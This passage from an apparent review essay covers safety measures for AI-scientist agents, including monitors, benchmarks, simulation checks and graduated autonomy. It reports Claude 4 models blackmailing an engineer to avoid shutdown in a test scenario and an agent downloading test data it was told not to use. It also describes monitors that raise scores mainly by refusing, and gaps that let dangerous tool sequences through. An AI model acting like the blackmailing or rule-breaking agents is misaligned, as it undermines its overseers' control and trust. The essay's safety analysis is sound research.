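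The team also created SciSafetyBench, which has 240 risky research tasks in six fields and 120 tasks involving 30 simulated tools. The research tasks are split equally among four sources of risk, adapted from the 2024 preprint: open malice, concealed malice, unintended consequences, and work that is dangerous to carry out. Each tool is a function with settings, such as reactor temperature, and a list of hazardous values or combinations. Testing agents with these tools comes much closer to measuring behavioural safety than counting refused questions does.

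Zhu and colleagues report a safety gain of about 35%, which matches a rise from 2.45 to 3.30 on a five-point scale across 20 biology tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge and the request monitor switched off. The experimental stage was also off, so the judge was scoring written research. With the request monitor on, the score reached 4.83, but the system rejected 90% of the tasks and each rejection automatically scored 5. The two tasks it accepted therefore averaged about 3.3, the same as without the monitor. The monitor raised the average by refusing tasks and seems not to have made the accepted work any safer.

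The results for tool use are less encouraging. In the ordinary case of an honest scientist with a risky experiment, only 43.3% of the agent's tool calls were safe without the monitor, and 50.0% were safe with it. The monitor helped far more when the instructions were malicious, raising the rate from 5.8% to 47.5%.

### SciTrace judges the whole sequence

SafeScientist's monitors work separately, so a warning about the research idea doesn't reach the stage that plans the experiment. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared record of risk that every stage can read and update. The overall risk level normally matches the most serious warning so far, but certain combinations, such as dual-use biology with hazardous synthesis, raise it further.

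A second component checks each tool call against all the calls before it. The language model answers three questions, and SciTrace combines the answers into a score:

*s* = 0.4 × (harmful request) + 0.4 × (dangerous sequence) + *r*

The first two terms are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *r* is 0, 0.1 or 0.2 if the call itself is safe, uncertain or unsafe, respectively. SciTrace allows the call if *s* is below 0.4, blocks it if *s* is above 0.5, and suggests a safer alternative in between. In one task, three routine steps together produced detailed information about a dangerous bacterium's drug resistance, and SciTrace redirected the agent to a harmless organism.

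Under these weights, a dangerous sequence in response to a harmless request scores 0.4 if the latest call is safe on its own. SciTrace therefore never blocks such a sequence outright, and the safeguard depends on the quality of the alternative it suggests. This is reasonable when the scientist is honest, but it would be too lenient if the danger were severe and the alternative poor.

GPT-4o's tool calls were safe 45.5% of the time on its own, 81.2% with SafeScientist and 94.7% with SciTrace. In tests with another model, Qwen2.5-72B, most of the gain over SafeScientist came from the check on sequences, which alone raised the rate from 78.1% to 89.7%. Adding only the shared warnings raised it to 79.2%, and adding both raised it to 92.5%.

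The best evidence for Tang and co-authors' distinction comes from 80 tasks in which SafeScientist's tool monitor approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace caught 63 of them. It did worst in information science, catching nine of 14. In one case it missed, an agent looked up a staff directory, a publication database and salary bands, and so assembled sensitive profiles of employees. The designers had tuned the sequence check mainly for physical synthesis, which suggests that each field will need its own examples of individually harmless steps that become harmful in combination.

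These numbers should be treated with caution. All four models that Swaminathan and colleagues used date from 2024. The tools are simulated, so a call counts as "safe" if its settings are acceptable. GPT-4o assigned the safety scores, and in an informal check on 60 tasks its scores correlated with human ones at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry but only 0.62 in physics and materials science. SciTrace also took 37% to 44% longer to run than SafeScientist.

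The two papers also report different results for SafeScientist. Zhu and colleagues measured about 50% safe tool calls with their monitor, far below the 81.2% in the later paper. The later test may have given credit for requests that the system rejected before using any tool. The scores that Swaminathan and colleagues list for two older AI scientists running on Llama-3.1-70B are identical to those in the SafeScientist paper, so they may not have rerun those systems. The comparison of SciTrace with and without its components is more trustworthy than the comparison between different systems.

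### The missing test of harmless work

Neither team tested its system on harmless tasks to see how often it refused needlessly. Every task in SciSafetyBench is risky, and both teams count a higher rejection rate as better, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

This matters even within the benchmark, because Zhu and co-authors define half of the research tasks as coming from users with no harmful intent. With GPT-4o, SciTrace rejected 95% of tasks. If that rate covers all 240 tasks, it accepted 12. Even if all 12 came from well-meaning users, it rejected 108 of their 120 requests. Some of those refusals were surely right, but SafeScientist includes a "warning" label for research that is risky and still worth doing, and few tasks can receive that label when 95% are rejected.

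Swaminathan and colleagues deny that SciTrace relies on blanket refusal. Its rate of direct refusals was 5.9 percentage points higher than SafeScientist's, its rate of safe redirections 12.2 points higher and its rate of safe completions 19.2 points higher. These figures can't describe the research tasks, because SciTrace rejected over 90% of those, which leaves no room for such a rise in completions. They probably describe the tool tasks, which are also risky.

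The 2023 benchmark SciMT-Safety already measured how helpfully a model answered benign questions, as well as its refusals. Tang and colleagues propose that a human expert review the balance between safety and performance whenever safety constraints make an agent perform worse. That review needs a measure of how well the agent does ordinary science, which a laboratory choosing between SafeScientist and SciTrace doesn't have.

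### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Research at Anthropic comes closer to showing whether training can work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent, as Tang and colleagues would have predicted.

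Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these brought it to about 1%. Chats in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas did about as well with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader audit.

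This raises a difficulty for a training method based on records of what experts do. It suggests that the records should include why an expert chose one step and rejected another, which an automatic log won't capture. It also weakens the claim that agents need data about actions, since training on conversations alone changed how the model used tools. But the tests concerned temptation, and a model can know that blackmail is wrong without special training. An AI scientist may cause an explosion because it doesn't know that two reagents react, and ethical reasoning won't give it that knowledge. Expert records are probably more useful for teaching hazards than for teaching values.

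Written principles, which Tang and colleagues list under the alignment of language models, seem to help agents too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The method also substantially reduced the kind of misbehaviour that Kutasov and colleagues studied.

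Training also works better when there is something reliable to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods against ten known failures, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers. Each failure already had a public benchmark. A good benchmark for harmful sequences in the laboratory might therefore speed up training as well as testing.

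Others at Anthropic are less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading it. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), found that the model often called such an attack harmful when researchers asked about it separately. An AI scientist might likewise recognise laboratory hazards when asked about them and still create one during its work.

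## How would feedback from the laboratory limit what an AI scientist does?

A well-trained AI scientist will still make mistakes, so the third part of the framework limits the damage they can do. Tang and colleagues tie the limits on an agent's tools to feedback from the physical world, the law and science because the right limit depends on the conditions. For example, opening a valve may be safe at 20°C and dangerous at 200°C. A rule based on the temperature reading could allow the action at 20°C and block it at 200°C, which a fixed list of permitted tools could not do.

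Nearly all the mechanisms Tang and colleagues describe use physical feedback, and the researchers don't explain how an agent would learn of a new law or a retracted paper. ChemCrow partly solves this problem for laws. According to *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, ChemCrow checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals and weapons precursors. When a government bans a compound, ChemCrow's limits change as soon as someone adds it to the list.

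In the 2024 preprint, Tang and colleagues described the same "safety check", a standard procedure for controlling the use of risky tools, under both agent alignment and agent regulation. The 2025 article keeps it only under regulation and uses alignment to teach agents how experts work. The boundary is still blurred, because the article places graduated autonomy under alignment and training on experts' actions under regulation. It would be clearer to classify safeguards by whether they still work when the agent attempts something dangerous. A locked valve can still stop the agent at that point, but training has already failed. By that test, graduated autonomy is regulation and training on experts' actions is alignment.

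### Do agents need outside limits?

Outside limits matter largely because early tests suggested that agents did not reliably notice hazards or follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues first released LabSafety Bench in 2024 as a set of 765 multiple-choice questions. They later added 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, and none of the 19 models they tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards.

Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, tested agents on a real instrument. Their system, AILA, operates an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. On 100 tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had led earlier tests on materials questions, did much worse, often because it passed a task to the wrong specialist agent. In one case, GPT-4o was told only to change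 the cantilever, the part that holds the tip, but also made risky tip movements. Mandal and colleagues call such unrequested actions "sleepwalking".

The models in the microscope study date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are now dated. A more recent survey, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), still relies on the finding that models that give good answers don't reliably do competent laboratory work. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), Bai, Zhao and colleagues cite newer tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions. They conclude that physical safeguards must not depend on the model refusing.

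Refusing is even harder when the instruction is harmless but the situation makes it dangerous to follow. *SayDo* (2026) tests this with eleven robot tasks, six of them in a laboratory. A label, a sample record, the layout or the robot's own previous action reveals the hazard, and the only safe response is to decline and tell a person. In early versions, models that faced a hazard immediately often suspected a test, so the designers now put one or two harmless tasks first. A laboratory that tests its own agent should do the same, because an agent may be more careful when it suspects a test.

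Agents also can't safely learn these lessons by trial and error on real equipment. According to *LABSHIELD* (2026), another safety benchmark, laboratory hazards are often hard to see, as with transparent glassware, and the harm they cause is usually irreversible.

### Trying the experiment in simulation

Tang and colleagues would therefore let agents make their mistakes in a simulated laboratory. An agent could learn there that mishandling a biological sample spreads contamination, without contaminating anything. They propose three ways to judge the simulation:

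- Physical fidelity compares its results with those of real experiments.
- Process fidelity compares its sequence of steps with recorded laboratory procedures.
- Error propagation analysis examines how uncertainty in the simulation affects the decision.

The error in a simulation's predictions is easy to neglect, but it affects whether an experiment is safe. Suppose a simulation predicts that a reaction will peak at 140°C in a vessel with a limit of 150°C. If the prediction has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3°C, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 1 in 2,300. If the standard deviation is 10°C, the chance is about 1 in 6. Only the first risk might be acceptable, even though the predicted temperature is the same. Tang and colleagues don't specify how accurate a simulation must be before an agent may rely on it.

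A system at Argonne National Laboratory uses such a check. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) had language models turn a plain description of an experiment into commands for several laboratory robots. The commands first ran in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory. If a robot hit something or reached for a missing plate, the simulation stopped and returned a description of the error, and the models revised the commands.

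Hsu and colleagues tested six models on PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. GPT-5 made no errors. The other five left out the commands to open the thermocycler, which heats and cools the samples, and the plate reader before the robot arm inserted a plate. On real equipment, the arm would have pushed the plate into a closed device. The simulation caught the error each time, and these models needed two or three runs to produce commands that passed.

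One protocol passed the simulation even though Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had left out the step that peels the seal off the plate, which the plate reader needs for correct results. The simulation covered the movement of robots and plates but not liquids, chemistry or biology, so the missing step caused no error in it. A researcher noticed the omission. Comparing the protocol with a recorded human run would also have revealed it, but laboratories have such recordings only for experiments they have already done.

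Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not catch every error when it checked its own work with the simulation switched off. Hsu and colleagues gave it a flawed plan that put two plates in the reader at once. It found that conflict and another that its first correction had created, then declared the protocol ready, even though the robot would still have pushed plates into closed devices. This was a single trial with one model, but it shows why a check should use information that the agent's own reasoning lacks.

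Building a digital twin takes skilled work, which Bai and colleagues also assign to the agents. Given a scientific goal, photographs of a room and access to its equipment, their system builds the twin, develops the robot's skills and runs the experiment. In one test, it modelled how liquid moves through the tubes of an existing chemistry platform. In twelve trials that the agent hadn't used to calibrate the model, its predicted arrival times were off by less than 1.4 seconds, over journeys of five to ten minutes. Physical fidelity requires this kind of evidence, but the test covered only the flow of a solvent with the reactor's lamp off, so it doesn't show that the twin can predict a dangerous reaction.

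When agents build the twin themselves, they may also repeat its errors in their plans. An agent that leaves a shelf out of its model of the room will plan a path through the shelf, and the simulation will not detect the collision. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that collision checks cover only the geometry in the model, so they also use speed limits, force sensors that stop the robot on unexpected contact, and a separate control that lets a person stop the whole experiment.

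### Checks before and during an action

Tang and colleagues want a safety check, covering direct and indirect effects, before an agent uses a risky tool. *Safe-SDL* turns this into a fixed sequence. The agent requests an action, and the system reserves the equipment, simulates the action and compares the result with the safety limits. The equipment moves only after these steps, and sensors must confirm the outcome before the next action. In the paper's main example, an agent asks to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300°C, so the system rejects the command, and the agent plans to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes instead. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented case but doesn't name the reaction.

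A second safeguard operates while the equipment is running. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive when the laboratory is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The controller accepts only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. If the agent's command breaks this rule, the controller substitutes the closest command that obeys it. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100°C, so that *h* = 100 − *T*, and *γ* is 0.1 per minute. At 60°C the temperature may rise by up to 4°C a minute, at 95°C by only 0.5°C, and at 100°C not at all.

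This rule, called a control barrier function, comes with a mathematical guarantee that the temperature never crosses the limit. The guarantee holds whatever the agent intends or misunderstands, and no alignment method can provide that. But it requires a correct model of how the reactor heats up and enough cooling to follow the rule. If a reaction releases heat faster than the cooling can remove it, no permitted command will keep the reactor safe.

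### The cost in speed

For tools that could cause serious harm, Tang and colleagues suggest that a committee of human experts approve each use in advance. They admit that more thorough checks "inevitably increase response latency" and may rule out some real-time uses. Mandal and colleagues decided against human review of risky actions because waiting for people would have slowed their microscope too much. Instead, they withheld the instructions for critical operations, such as laser alignment, from the agent and left those operations to trained people.

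Having an expert approve every command can cause long delays. In the main experiment by Bai and colleagues, which made quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals), the liquid-handling robot carried out 236 commands. At two minutes each, expert approval would have taken nearly eight hours. A person approved the overall plan instead. The system then recorded a digital fingerprint of the reviewed liquid-handling protocol, and the equipment would reject any altered version. Approving a whole plan also lets the reviewer see how its steps combine, which matters when each step looks harmless on its own. This approach suits experiments that people can plan in advance, but an agent that changes course after each result would need new approval each time.

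Tang and colleagues propose sorting decisions by urgency into three layers. The fast layer handles immediate dangers with responses that people have tested in advance. A medium layer uses live feedback for complex decisions that can wait a little, and a deliberative layer assesses longer-term risks more fully. Bai and colleagues took a similar approach because their agent reasoned too slowly for a chemical workflow. The agent turned successful procedures into tested scripts that run without the language model, and it takes over again only when conditions differ from those the script covers.

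The fast layer is the hardest to get right because there is no time to correct a wrong response. Even stopping can be unsafe, because if a robot stops stirring a heat-releasing reaction, unreacted chemicals can build up and then react all at once. Some processes, such as a heating technique that passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, are too fast for any deliberation. For these, *Safe-SDL* recommends limiting the energy available and fitting passive devices such as rupture disks, which release pressure even if all the software has failed.

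### Critics that read the record

Tang and colleagues also propose critic models, which look for errors, biases and harmful recommendations in another model's work. The monitors in SafeScientist and SciTrace are examples. Some critics would be adversarial, trained to find ways to exploit the AI scientist.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested critics on data analysis. Their AI scientist records every action, and separate audit agents can search that record. The team inserted errors into a paper about one of its projects and gave eight people an hour to find them. The four who had an audit agent found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and the code, a reported 14-fold improvement.

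That figure is unreliable because the second group found only one inserted error between them. If they had found two, the improvement would have been sevenfold. The audit agents clearly helped, but a sample of eight people is too small to establish by how much.

A larger comparison shows why the critic needs a good record. Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims and asked an audit agent to find the false ones. The agent scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the written report, on a scale where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. An audit agent also found that the AI scientist had downloaded test data after being told not to. The team restored an earlier version of the project and continued from there.

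Physical damage in a laboratory can't be rolled back like a software change, so a critic there has to examine the plan before the robot acts. The record the critic needs may also be incomplete. Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell failure from success.

### Earning more freedom

Tang and colleagues leave the stages of graduated autonomy open, but *Safe-SDL* defines six levels:

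| Level | Who controls the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do the work and the AI advises |
| 1 | A person approves each step |
| 2 | The AI acts while a person watches continuously |
| 3 | The AI acts alone within strict limits, with a person on standby |
| 4 | The AI works alone for long periods, with periodic checks |
| 5 | The AI is fully independent, which *Safe-SDL* considers unachievable at present |

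To move from level 2 to level 3, a system needs a clean record, typically over hundreds of operations. A safety incident automatically sends it back to a lower level until people have found the cause and confirmed the fix. Automatic demotion is a valuable addition to Tang and colleagues' proposal, because a laboratory that depends on an agent will be reluctant to restrict it.

If an AI scientist completes 300 laboratory operations without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate may be acceptable for spills of buffer solution but not for releases of toxic gas. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 operations without an incident, all similar to the ones the agent will do next.

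Other things matter besides the record, as a hypothetical case from medicine shows. A regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments, but only from a short list of mild creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The short list would probably do more for safety than the patient counts. A problem that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 60% chance of not appearing among the first 500, but a mild cream would limit the harm when it did appear. Acne cases also resemble one another, so results from the early patients would be a fair guide to results in later ones. But an AI scientist's next experiment may be unlike anything it has done before, and a long clean record of moving liquids is weak evidence that it can safely make an unstable compound. It should therefore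 earn freedom separately for each kind of work.

### Hazards that no sensor detects

The same problem affects simulation. A digital twin is most reliable for familiar reactions, where it is least needed. For new ones, *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions about how much heat they might release until experiments provide better data. Chemists already do this by trying a new reaction with a tiny quantity and measuring the heat before making more. An AI scientist could do the same, and feedback from a small trial would be more useful than a detailed simulation based on guesses. But this doesn't work well for pathogens, since a tiny quantity of a virus can multiply.

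Real feedback can mislead too. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument identified molecules by mass and couldn't tell the two apart, so the system carried on and ended up with a complex mixture. This only ruined an experiment, but the same confusion could lead an agent to heat the wrong substance. Adding a second instrument based on a different principle fixed the problem.

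No instrument can detect what people will later do with a result. If a pesticide chemist's robot makes a close relative of a nerve agent, every sensor reading can still be normal. Tang and colleagues suggest that agents simulate the long-term consequences of their actions, but a digital twin of the laboratory doesn't include the people who will read the published paper. Reviewing the project beforehand and controlling the ingredients protect better against misuse.
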